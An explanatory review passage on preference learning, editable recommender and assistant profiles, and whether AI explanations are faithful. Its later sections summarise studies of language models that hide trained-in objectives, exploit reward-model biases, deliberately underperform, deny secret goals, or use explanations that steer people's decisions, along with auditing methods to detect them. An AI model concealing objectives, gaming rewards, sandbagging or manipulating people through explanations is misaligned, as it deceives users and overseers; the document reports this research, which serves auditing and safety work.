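Wojtowicz and colleagues reduce the list to ten or fifteen dimensions and let people respond to them in ordinary language. They prepare the dimensions automatically. For a chosen subject, such as films, a language model is given 100 pairs of options and lists five reasons why someone might choose each one. It then condenses the reasons into dimensions such as "humor intensity" and "emotional depth". For each dimension, the model compares many pairs of films, choosing the one with more of that quality, and a statistical procedure turns these judgements into a score for every film. Finally, the method finds the direction in the films' numerical representations that best predicts the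 scores.

Each dimension now has a name that a person can read and a direction that a learning program can use. The program learns only how much the person cares about these ten dimensions and ignores the thousands of other differences between two films.

After each choice, the system shows what it would infer about the three dimensions on which the two films differed most, in statements such as "You love humor intensity" or "You aren't into action intensity". Wojtowicz and colleagues tried two ways of letting people respond. People could either keep or remove each statement, or change its level to another of five: prefer to skip, aren't into, are indifferent to, like, and love.

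Here is an example with invented values. Over four choices, the system makes statements about humour worth 2, 1, 2 and −1.

| Response to the last statement | Values counted | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2, 1, 2, −1 | 1.0 |
| Remove it | 2, 1, 2, 0 | 1.25 |
| Change it to "like", worth 1 | 2, 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 |

Removing a statement has the same effect as saying "indifferent", so a person who can only keep or remove statements cannot say that the opposite is true.

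The averages don't become the weights directly. The program looks for the weights that minimise

misfit to the choices + (λ/2) × (size of the weights)² + (μ/2) × (distance from the feedback)²

The number λ sets the penalty on extreme weights, and μ sets how much the feedback counts. When μ is zero, the feedback has no effect, and as μ grows, the weights follow it more closely. An edit therefore influences the weights but doesn't fully determine them. Someone who removes every statement about action films but keeps choosing them may still end up with a positive weight for action.

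The edit can also move weights the person never mentioned. If the program has to explain the same choices with less weight on action, it may put more on visual spectacle. Scaling can also change the weights. Before using the feedback, the program scales it so that its overall size matches that of the weights it would have learned from choices alone. Suppose the feedback averages 3 for humour and 4 for action, which gives a combined size of 5, and the weights from choices also have size 5. If the person removes all the action statements, the program scales humour up from 3 to 5, even though the person said nothing new about humour. With ten dimensions the effect would usually be smaller, but the person would see no warning on the screen.

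### What happened when people edited

Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and recruited 450 people for a study of moral dilemmas and 449 for one on films. After five practice rounds, each person made 20 choices. One group only made choices, one could also keep or remove statements, and one could also pick levels. They measured accuracy by hiding one of the 20 choices at a time and predicting it from the other 19.

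In the group that only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted choices more accurately than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation between options, so making them readable doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

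The next table shows what people's edits added to that. The first column uses settings tuned on other participants' data, and the second uses the live system's settings. The last column shows how strongly people preferred a summary of their preferences with their edits over one without them, where zero means no preference.

| Subject and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned settings | Accuracy gain, live settings | Preference for the edited summary |
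|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| Dilemmas, pick a level | 2.3 | 1.1 (not significant) | 0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | 0.1 (not significant) | 1.07 |
| Films, pick a level | 2.6 | 0.5 (not significant) | 1.37 |

The largest gain was 4.5 percentage points, or about one more correct prediction in every 22 choices. The settings used live gave the feedback too much weight, and under those settings only one of the four gains was significant. Wojtowicz and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 50 people to set this weight for each new subject. The edits helped most when the system had data on only a few choices, and helped less as it got more.

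People liked the edited summaries in every case, including the one in which keeping or removing statements about films did not improve predictions. They also rated the edited model's predictions higher. Silva and colleagues' participants showed a similar gap between ratings and performance. One explanation is that people prefer a description they have just helped to write. Another is that the accuracy test misses something by treating a person's next choice as their true preference. Someone who says they want fewer action films may sincerely hold that preference but often fail to act on it. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

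Simulations suggest that what people say they prefer doesn't fully match what they choose. With the live settings, simulated people who reported their preferences accurately, apart from occasional slips, gained 5.7 points on dilemmas from picking levels, while real people gained 1.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that real people may consistently overstate or understate some preferences. The wording could contribute to this. The lowest level of one dimension for dilemmas reads "You downplay moral integrity", which few people would leave on the screen even if it described their choices.

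The evidence on whether edits changed the model as intended is indirect. The researchers tested whether predictions improved and whether people approved of the result. They did not report whether removing a statement about action reduced the weight on action without changing the other weights. Participants edited statements about single choices, and could compare the final summaries but not edit them.

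The method also depends on developers, who choose the subject and the collection of options, and on a language model, which picks the dimensions. Someone who avoids films with a particular actor would find no statement to correct, so the missing-feature problem remains even though the format is friendlier.

Chatbot answers seem to be a harder case than films. Wojtowicz and colleagues derived fifteen dimensions from a set of 50 answers, including conciseness, clarity and practicality, but did not test them with people. The fifteen dimensions accounted for only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for the ten film dimensions. They also overlapped more. The other fourteen together accounted for 62% of the variation in practicality, so asking for less practical answers would probably change several other qualities too.

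## What happens when people are given an editable profile of their preferences?

Participants in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study could not edit the final summary of their preferences. Some recommendation systems and AI assistants do let each user directly edit a preference profile, the system's stored description of what that user likes or wants.

### Replacing numbers with a paragraph

Most recommenders describe each user with a long list of numbers. In matrix factorisation, a standard method, a program gives every user and every film a list, and adjusts the lists until together they reproduce the ratings people gave. No single number stands for "likes comedies", so users who want different recommendations have to change what they watch. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (2022) proposed describing users in text instead, "short and clear enough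 for someone to review and edit directly".

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built such a system from people's reviews of films and hotels:

1. Find the feature that each review is mainly about, such as a hotel's pool, and the rating that came with it.
2. Score each feature by how strongly the user feels about it, how often they mention it and how consistent their ratings are.
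3. Give a language model five reviews for each of the five top features, and prompt it to summarise them as a short profile.
4. Train a second language model to predict the user's rating of a film or hotel from the profile and the title alone.

Suppose a traveller has reviewed 40 hotels on a scale from −1 to 1. Ten reviews are about the pool and average 0.6, while four are about breakfast and average −0.8. If both features have the maximum consistency score of 2, the pool scores 0.6 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.30 and breakfast scores 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.16. The pool takes priority, although the traveller feels more strongly about breakfast. A rarely mentioned preference can drop out of the profile, much as the coffee robot's demonstrations contained little information about the laptop.

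The short profiles predicted ratings about as well as the hidden numbers did. On average, predictions for films missed the real rating by 0.68 stars, against 0.69 for matrix factorisation. For hotels, the figures were 0.61 and 0.60. Five master's students judged 50 profiles of each kind, but the people whose preferences the profiles described never saw them. The students found nearly 90% of the profiles relevant to the reviews and about a quarter too wordy.

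To test editing, Ramos and colleagues had a language model add a liking for a particular feature to the profiles of 200 users who had not expressed it. The recommender then ranked 100 items with that feature and 100 without it. For every feature they tried, the edit increased the share of top-ten items that had it. Dislikes were harder to add. Since the average rating was four stars out of five, nearly all the profiles contained only likes, so the recommender was trained on few dislikes.

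### An edit that left the ranking alone

*Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, September 2026) repeated the work and found similar accuracy, with an average error of 0.69 stars for films. Mamie and van den Bergh then rewrote the profile of a fan of romantic comedies to make crime and mystery the favourite genre, and had the recommender rate 330 films, 110 from each of three genres.

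Predicted ratings for crime films rose by 0.086 stars, but they also rose by 0.066 for action films and 0.059 for romances. The differences between genres were not significant (p = 0.60). The share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28% to 30%. A milder edit, which added a liking for action scenes, raised predicted ratings for all three genres by about 0.2 stars.

Mamie and van den Bergh trace this to the training data. Every example was a film that the user had chosen to watch and review, so the recommender never saw a romance fan paired with a film they would not have picked. It could predict ratings well enough with

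predicted rating = the user's generosity + the film's general appeal

Suppose one film's appeal is 0.4 and another's is −0.1 (invented numbers). If an edit raises the user's generosity from 3.8 to 4.0, the predicted ratings rise from 4.2 and 3.7 to 4.4 and 3.9, and the films stay in the same order. The real recommender behaved much like this. Across 25 profiles and 24 films, the match between a particular profile and a particular film explained only 4% of the variation in predicted ratings, or 16% when the recommender also received a description of each film.

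In another test, they mixed one film a user had reviewed with 99 the user had not, and recorded where each recommender ranked the reviewed film.

| Recommender | Average position of the user's film (1 is the top, 0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, trained to rank films | 0.81 |
| The most popular films first, for everyone | 0.70 |
| Matrix factorisation, trained to predict ratings | 0.55 |
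| Written profile and film title | 0.54 |
| Written profile, film title and description | 0.51 |

The written profile did worse than a list that wasn't tailored to the user. The original accuracy test could not show this because it ranked only films that each user had already chosen.

This conflicts with the rise that Ramos and colleagues found in their editing test. Their test covered 200 users, while the reproduction's genre test started from a single profile, so the genre test is not enough to dismiss the earlier result. Both results could be right if edits mainly reorder a few closely matched titles. But the analysis of 25 real profiles suggests that the recommender hardly uses their content. If so, users could edit an accurate description of their taste and still get nearly the same list of films, which would make the profile readable but not correctable. Mamie and van den Bergh blame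 the training method rather than the written format, and suggest training the recommender to rank films, including ones the user did not choose.

### Asking for less and getting more

*SteerEval* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested recommenders without this kind of training. A general-purpose language model read a user's profile and each film's title and description, then predicted a score. The researchers added a sentence to the profile asking for more or less of one topic. The topics were 19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies", each tested with ten users. The researchers measured how often a film with the topic ranked above one without it. Random ordering would give 50%.

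Asking for more of a topic worked for 89 of the 94 topics, and asking for less worked for 76. But the effects were small, with an average rise of 4.8 percentage points and an average fall of 2.7. For films in which the dog dies, the fall was about 0.1 points, so someone who asked to avoid them would notice no difference.

Much of the problem was that the model lacked information about the films, such as whether the dog dies. When the researchers added this information to the descriptions, the average fall grew from 2.7 points to 16.8. Users can name a feature in plain words, but the recommender may be unable to detect it. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and dated, and a current one would probably have more information about films. Zhou and colleagues also had to drop 53 content warnings because the model often refused the request or misread it.

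A faster kind of recommender converts the profile and the film descriptions into numbers and ranks films by their similarity to the profile. It did better than the language model on requests for more of a topic, but on requests for less, it moved films with that topic up the list by 4.7 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, makes a profile more similar to films about it. With such a system, deleting "likes horror" might work, but adding "hates horror" would backfire, and users couldn't tell this from reading the profile.

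Rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because no old statement remained to contradict the new one, but rewriting would take the user more effort. The edits in this study all came from templates and language models, so the results can't show how well people would word their own.

### Instagram's list of topics

Instagram offers the public an editable profile called Your Algorithm, which it announced in *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). The feature launched in the United States on 10 December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page, worldwide in English.

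Instagram shows users an AI-written summary of the topics it has inferred they care about. They can ask for more or less of a topic, or add a new one, and the change applies across the app. Some recommended posts carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change that preference. The label puts the explanation next to the post it affects, unlike the separate colour chart that participants in Sanneman and colleagues' study struggled with.

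However, the topics only partly determine the ranking. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, lists some of the predictions used to rank suggested posts. They include how long a user will spend in Reels after opening one from the feed, how likely they are to scroll to the next post, and how likely they are to open the comments or turn on the sound. Another is how informative a post is, as judged by a language model. The system's objective depends on how it combines these predictions, but Your Algorithm doesn't show them to users or let users change how much each one counts.

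Someone may enjoy running videos but want to spend less time watching them. The summary correctly lists running as an interest, so they have no mistake to fix. If they ask for less running, the system may show them just as many videos about something else. In terms of the coffee robot example, they can see some of the features but none of the weights.

Bell (2026) pointed out in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that users also can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. They can open a separate "Following" view, which Meta describes as unpersonalised. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* that the company was testing easier ways to reach the topic list, but that the tests left out some of users' biggest requests.

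The aim of ranking is now a political question. Australia is consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, responded that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction also falls sharply. In *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, Constantin (2026) replied that the bill's supporters regard engagement and time on the platform as the harm, so they want engagement to fall. The drop in satisfaction is a better objection, as is Mosseri's point that chronological feeds fill with posts from companies. Editing a list of topics gives users no say in this trade-off.

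### Do people use feed controls, and do they work?

Instagram's announcement gives no figures for how many people edit their topics or how much their feeds change. Social Media Today predicted that few people would do so, but offered no data. Other sources have better evidence on older controls.

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States about the "Not interested" button. Of these users, 44% didn't know the button existed. Among those who did, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, or about 46% of everyone surveyed. Not knowing about the button seems to have been a bigger obstacle than laziness, though pressing a button takes less effort than editing a profile.

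The same researchers set up automated accounts that watched videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* examined data from 22,722 volunteers with real accounts and found much weaker effects, which Engadget reported as follows.

| YouTube control | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
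|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The gap between 88% and 11% for the same button may partly reflect differences between the accounts. The automated accounts had short histories and sent a consistent signal, while real people have years of viewing history and keep watching many kinds of videos. The studies may also have counted unwanted videos differently. The lower figure is probably closer to what most users experience.

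*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested TikTok's controls on accounts with identical histories. An automated account first showed interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting by watching every video on that topic among 200 in its feed. The researchers then made copies of the account. Some copies skipped videos on the topic, and others marked them "Not Interested". After another 200 videos, half of the copies went back to watching the topic. The researchers ran the experiment five times for each topic.

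Skipping and marking both reduced the unwanted videos. Marking usually worked better, although TikTok puts the option in the Share menu or behind a long press. But once the accounts started watching the topic again, it often took over their feeds, more so with cooking and fitness than with betting.

Someone who starts watching cooking videos again may have changed their mind, so the return of a topic isn't always a fault. But someone trying to give up betting may watch one betting video in a weak moment and still want their earlier instruction to stand. If the system treats a button press as just one more signal, later viewing can outweigh it. A written profile could instead hold a lasting instruction. Kaplan and colleagues' method of copying accounts would be a good way to check whether Instagram's topic edits last.

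### Sliders for a language model

Chatbot users can state a preference in the prompt, but ordinary language is vague about degree. One participant in a study by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted a text cut to half its length and got one cut to a fifth. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, which reports the study, presents a tool that turns phrases in a prompt, such as "funny" or "three paragraphs", into sliders, menus and switches. As the language model writes, the tool adjusts the probability of each possible next word to fit the settings. Afterwards it can highlight the words each setting influenced.

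Twelve people reproduced set texts, each with four required qualities, both with the tool and with ordinary prompting. On average, they achieved 3.61 of the four qualities with the tool and 3.31 without it (p = 0.036). Their ratings differed far more, with sense of control at 6.25 out of seven with the tool and 4.08 without it, and transparency at 6.17 with it and 3.08 without. Sliders accounted for 86% of adjustments, and people used them mainly for tone. Some had to push a slider to its maximum to find out what it meant. Eight of the 12 preferred ordinary prompting for simple tasks.

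The tool also suggested preferences and kept earlier versions, so the sliders may not account for all of the benefit. The sliders show what people have asked for, not what a system has inferred about them.

In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) showed people an inferred profile of how they liked to be asked questions, rather than of what they wanted. Their system generates a custom interface for a task, such as a planning page, and asks the user about its design along the way. Three people used it for three or four days. From the fourth session, the system adapted to a profile with six dimensions, including how many questions each person liked and how prominent the questions should be.

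All three participants broadly recognised themselves in their profiles. They preferred six sliders to a checklist of question types, and wanted a single profile for all tasks, with small adjustments. But they gave these views in an interview, which doesn't test whether moving a slider would have had the effect they wanted. Recognition is also weak evidence that a profile is accurate. A person's own history was hardly better than the group's at predicting whether they would respond to a question, and for one participant it was slightly worse. It was more useful for predicting how they felt about being asked. The profile also missed people's reasons. One participant wanted more questions because they couldn't tell whether the system was searching the internet.

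A stored profile is useful only for preferences that last, and people may make many choices afresh each time. An earlier study of 12 people by the same researchers found little sign that design preferences carried over from one session to the next, though it had only six comparable pairs of choices.

### Reading an assistant's memory

AI assistants such as ChatGPT save written notes about their users and draw on them in later conversations. Users can read and delete these notes, so memory is another editable profile. In early 2026, OpenAI's help page told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that only 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, while ChatGPT made the rest automatically. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) put the automatic share at 96%, after searching conversations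 for phrases that signal a request to remember something.

According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked. That leaves users to check a list they mostly didn't write. Some would welcome better tools for this. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study of AI companion users, one person wanted to mark memories as outdated or incorrect, and two others talked about inspecting, changing or deleting them. Another wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, which would spare people from searching the list. Merker and colleagues' robot similarly spares its owner a search by naming the feature it is unsure about.

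Rules set in advance could also reduce how much users have to check. *What should AI forget?* (2026) describes Fence, a prototype in which users choose categories of information that the assistant must never store. The interface shows when it has kept a conversation out of memory. Such rules can prevent unwanted notes, but users would still need to correct wrong notes on permitted subjects.

Users can easily see that a deleted note has gone from the list, but they may find it harder to tell whether the assistant's answers have changed. After the note "vegetarian" is deleted, the assistant may still suggest lentils because of something else it has stored, or because it suggests them to everybody. Marking a note as outdated could be riskier than deleting it. If the assistant looks up notes by similarity, as the faster recommender in *SteerEval* did with films, "no longer vegetarian" may bring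 up the same recipes as before.

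## Does the explanation describe the objective that drives the behaviour?

An assistant's list of notes can be easy to read but not account for everything the assistant suggests. A faithful explanation describes what drives a system's behaviour, and a clear explanation may not be faithful. The tool that produced it may highlight the wrong thing, or the system may lack the feature that matters. A language model's description of its own aims may be wrong. Someone can also design an explanation to steer its readers.

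### A reward for a missing block

Michaud and colleagues, whose *Seaquest* network predicted reward from the score display, found a stranger shortcut in a simpler game. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner, and earns 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a network on the true rewards from an expert's runs, so human mistakes could not have caused the shortcut.

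To calculate the reward correctly, the network would need the picture before each move to find the goal block, and the picture after the move to see whether the agent has covered it. A saliency map of the pixels suggested that the network mostly ignored the first picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to predict 1 whenever no goal block was visible after the move. This rule worked throughout training because the agent hides the block by covering it. They tested their guess on handmade pictures.

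| Picture after the move | Correct reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| The agent covers one of two goal blocks | 1 | Close to 0 |
| The agent has reached a goal, but many others remain | 1 | Strongly negative |

The researchers suspected a fault from the map and confirmed it with handmade pictures, but neither showed how much the fault mattered. When they put goal blocks in both corners, the network's predictions changed completely, yet agents trained on those predictions did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. The network now predicted about 0 at a goal and slightly less everywhere else, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do.

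The result in *Seaquest* was similar. With the score display removed, an agent trained on the learned reward scored 540 points, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the display in place, the scores were 712 and 1,746. The score display stood out most on the map, but it was apparently not essential for training a passable agent.

Saliency maps measure how much a score changes, while behaviour depends on which option scores highest. In the coffee example, raising the laptop's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers route A's score by 0.07, and the robot still takes route A. Raising it from 0.16 to 0.17 lowers the score by only 0.007, but the robot switches to route B. A tool that ranked changes by their effect on route A's score would treat the first change as ten times as important as the second.

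A strange reward can be harmful even when the agent plays well. Michaud and colleagues imagine adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the shortcut would head for that object and earn nothing. They also warn that their methods could give engineers a false sense of security, since the methods can reveal a fault but can't rule one out.

### When no known feature fits

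An accurate list of a robot's weights can still misrepresent what a person was trying to teach it. If the robot has no feature for distance from people, it may treat a person's corrections as being about a laptop, then accurately report that it now gives the laptop a high weight. Bobu and colleagues tried to catch this by having the robot check whether any of its features explained a correction.

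When someone pushes the arm, their robot calculates how the push changed each feature, and then the smallest push that would have had the same effect. A person who wanted that effect should have pushed about that hard. The robot's confidence in its interpretation is

β = k / (2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest push²))

where k is the number of separate directions in which a person can push and λ sets how much people are assumed to dislike effort.

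Suppose, with invented numbers, that a push of size 5 brings the cup closer to the table and that k/2λ is 1. If the person pushed almost straight down, a push of 4.9 might have been enough, which gives a confidence of about 1. If they were twisting the cup upright and it happened to sink, a push of 3 might have been enough, and the confidence falls to 1/16.

The robot then uses earlier pushes by people whose aims the researchers knew to convert β into a probability that its features explain the current push. It scales how much it learns from the push by this probability.

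In a study with 12 people, this significantly reduced errors when people corrected something for which the robot had no feature (p = 0.001). It made no significant difference when the robot had the right feature. People noticed less unwanted learning, but they didn't feel that the robot understood them better (p = 0.46). That seems fair, because disregarding a push doesn't help the robot learn what the person wanted.

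It would be useful to show people when β is low, because an owner who learned that none of the robot's features fitted their last correction would have a reason to distrust the weights on the screen. Bobu and colleagues left for later work the question of how to tell people what the robot has learned.

The warning would sometimes be wrong. The robot's measure of table distance favoured lowering the cup at once and keeping it low, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration could look poorly explained even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot correctly inferred what people wanted.

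Missed warnings are a bigger problem, as with the routes that avoided people's bodies and also happened to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots get richer sets of features, because one of the features will nearly always fit. A neural network with thousands of features could find a plausible explanation for almost any one correction. Only many varied corrections would show that no single explanation fitted them all.

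### Can a language model report its own aims?

People can ask a language model what it is trying to do, but it may be unable to describe its objective or may conceal it.

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that some models can describe behaviour they learned in training. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, could state "The code I write is insecure". An earlier paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data. This suggests models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

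*Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested something close to the coffee robot's list of weights. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices using set weights for different attributes. The weights estimated from the models' choices correlated closely with the intended ones (0.84 and 0.87). The models' reports of their weights also correlated with the estimated weights, and became more accurate after training on examples of accurate reports. Reports from the original models, which had not learned these preferences, showed almost no correlation with those weights, so the trained models were not just guessing what most people would want.

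The models in that study had no reason to hide anything, and their objectives were easy to express as numbers. *Did you lie?* (2026) found worse results with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers asked it 22 yes-or-no questions, including whether it would exploit a bias in a reward model against the user's wishes. Its answers were unreliable before and after training that gave it a known hidden objective. This is also a problem for lie detectors, because a model that doesn't know its own objective can give a false answer without lying.

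In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 an objective in its instructions and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. When the researchers questioned it afterwards, it always denied having a hidden objective.

Researchers then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them it gave a wrong answer, and in all of them it then truthfully stated whether its answer had been right. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives, yet the trained model usually admitted to having one when asked. Its detection score, which penalises both missed objectives and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. Under further questioning it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

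Only the confessions improved. The model pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before, and when a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. The test was also easier than an ordinary user's situation, because the model could read the objective in its instructions. Li and colleagues warn that the method may not work for objectives acquired in training, which a model may pursue without being able to describe them.

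### Auditing a model with a known secret

Researchers can test auditors by training a hidden objective into a model and asking them to find it, as Marks and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model exploited 52 quirks that reward models supposedly score highly, and concealed that it was doing so. Three of four human teams discovered the objective. In a later game, the auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and classified only one correctly.

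Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent investigate the models in AuditBench. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess described the model's hidden behaviour.

| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its general instructions | 35.5% |
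| Also have it continue many varied pieces of text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Also have it write many possible user messages | 53.2% |
| Also write the opening words of its replies, in many varied ways | 51.6% |
| Also adjust its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last row is an example of a misleading explanation. The adjusted models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Even a tool that found real evidence didn't always help. For a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool identified features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

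In the hardest group of models, the agent's success rate averaged only 22.2% across all the tools. These models had learned from example conversations and were then trained not to confess, using the most effective method.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of one language model, gave each a known behaviour, and trained a single small add-on that made every copy describe its own behaviour. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over invented ones. The researchers then attached the add-on to models it had not been trained on.

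An agent with this add-on succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' results reached 58%, so the advantage may be small.

They also tried it on a reconstruction of Marks and colleagues' model. Over 100 questions, the model's answers revealed two of its 52 behaviours without the add-on and 16 with it. But they never revealed the objective behind all 52, which was to get high ratings from reward models. A developer who corrected those 16 behaviours would leave that objective in place. Similarly, an owner might learn that the coffee robot passes too close to the laptop, the phone and the lamp without learning that it gives little weight to any of their belongings.

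The add-on also produced many false reports, tending to report some of the behaviours it was trained on even when a model had none of them. It was less good at finding behaviours that were already present in the original model. It described two of these in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers introduced the same behaviours later.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, avoid asking the model about itself. A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every word or part of a word) a score. They run the model and its earlier version on ordinary web text and calculate

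change = score from the trained model − score from the earlier version

They then list the words that most often show the largest increases. A model trained on documents about baking may raise its score for "cake" even in text about something else. On a model with the 52 biases, one pass found words related to about a third of them. The list only gives clues, since "cake" could appear on it whether the model recommends cake, warns against it or has learned false facts about baking it.

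*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) examined the internal features of models that had learned to promote an invented dessert brand, defend an ancient theory of planetary motion or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In two families of models, the feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run. But the ranking was based on comparing text in which the objective appeared with text in which it didn't, and an auditor who doesn't yet know the objective would have trouble assembling those two sets.

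Ordinary users couldn't run most of these audits. Shenoy and colleagues' add-on requires the model's weights, and *Diff Mining* requires word scores from both versions of the model. AuditBench's better prompting tools rely on writing part of the model's reply or leaving the chat format, and a normal chat window allows neither. Someone with only that window has roughly the access the agent had when it reached 35.5%, and would probably give up sooner. Users therefore depend on developers or outside auditors to run the audits and report the results honestly.

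### Explanations made to steer people

An explanation can change people's decisions even if it has no connection to the system's reasoning. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to judge whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a piece of text was biased or toxic. Participants saw an AI's prediction and how much each feature, such as occupation, had supposedly contributed to it.

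Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small network to predict how a person would respond to a given explanation. The network was right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. A program then started with random contributions and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted. Here is an invented example for someone the AI predicts to earn over $50,000.

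| Feature | Original contribution | Altered contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Education | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Hours worked | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Total | +0.7 | +0.1 |

Both totals support the prediction, but a person who reads the altered version has more reason to doubt it. The program never consulted the AI. The new numbers were connected to the AI only because the program discouraged totals that contradicted the AI's prediction.

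In one experiment, Li and Yin used this method to try to make people's decisions less fair, for example by leading them to judge that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the income, reoffending and biased-text tasks, participants' errors were significantly more unequal between groups than those of people who saw standard explanations, though not on every measure. The evidence was weaker in the toxicity task (p < 0.1).

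In another experiment, the explanations steered people towards a more accurate answer, calculated by combining the AI's prediction with a separate human judgement. Accuracy improved significantly in every task except toxicity, where people were already doing well. So an explanation can improve decisions while misdescribing the system, and a study that measures only decisions can't establish that an explanation is faithful.

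In both experiments, people rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong. The ratings are only indirect evidence for this, because each participant saw one kind of explanation and Li and Yin don't report asking anyone to look for tampering. But a robot's owner would be in much the same position, with one explanation and nothing to compare it with.

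A system might also learn to steer people without anyone intending it. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that estimate a person's trust, expectations and satisfaction, and are rewarded for the person's satisfaction as well as for doing the task. Such an agent might slow down after a mistake to rebuild trust. The researchers acknowledge that an agent able to influence someone's state of mind in good ways can use the same means to do harm, a problem they call "influential inseparability".

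Suppose the coffee robot were rewarded for its owner's satisfaction. It could keep the cup further from the laptop, but it would have to hold the cup less upright. Or it could keep taking route A while displaying a laptop weight of 0.4, and lose nothing until the owner noticed the mismatch.

Tsoi and colleagues reply that agents influence people anyway, and that designers can't limit an influence they haven't modelled. They suggest limiting how fast an agent may change a person's trust, or penalising the agent for reducing that person's autonomy. They haven't tested either safeguard. A speed limit would still allow slow manipulation, and could stop an honest robot from quickly lowering its owner's trust after it discovers a fault in itself. Li and Yin's results are also a reason to be cautious about the modelling itself, because the same model of how people react served both to mislead them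 and to help them.

### Testing an explanation against behaviour

The owner of the coffee robot can check its displayed weights without opening it up. Suppose the screen shows 0.6 for uprightness and 0.4 for the laptop. The owner sets up two choices, each between a direct route and a detour that tilts the cup more but stays further from the laptop.

| Uprightness lost on the detour | Laptop distance gained | Laptop weight above which the robot takes the detour |
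|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The threshold is the uprightness lost divided by the sum of that loss and the gain. If the display is faithful, the robot will take the first detour but not the second. A robot that actually used a laptop weight of 0.05 would take neither. One that used 0.35 would still take only the first, so the owner would need choices with closer thresholds to catch an error that small.

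The owner should also change things that the explanation leaves out. If the robot doesn't change its route when a person stands beside it, it may have no feature for people. If it does change its route, the list of weights is incomplete. Li and Yin's altered explanations would probably fail a similar test, in which someone changes the occupation that supposedly decided a prediction and checks whether the AI's answer changes.

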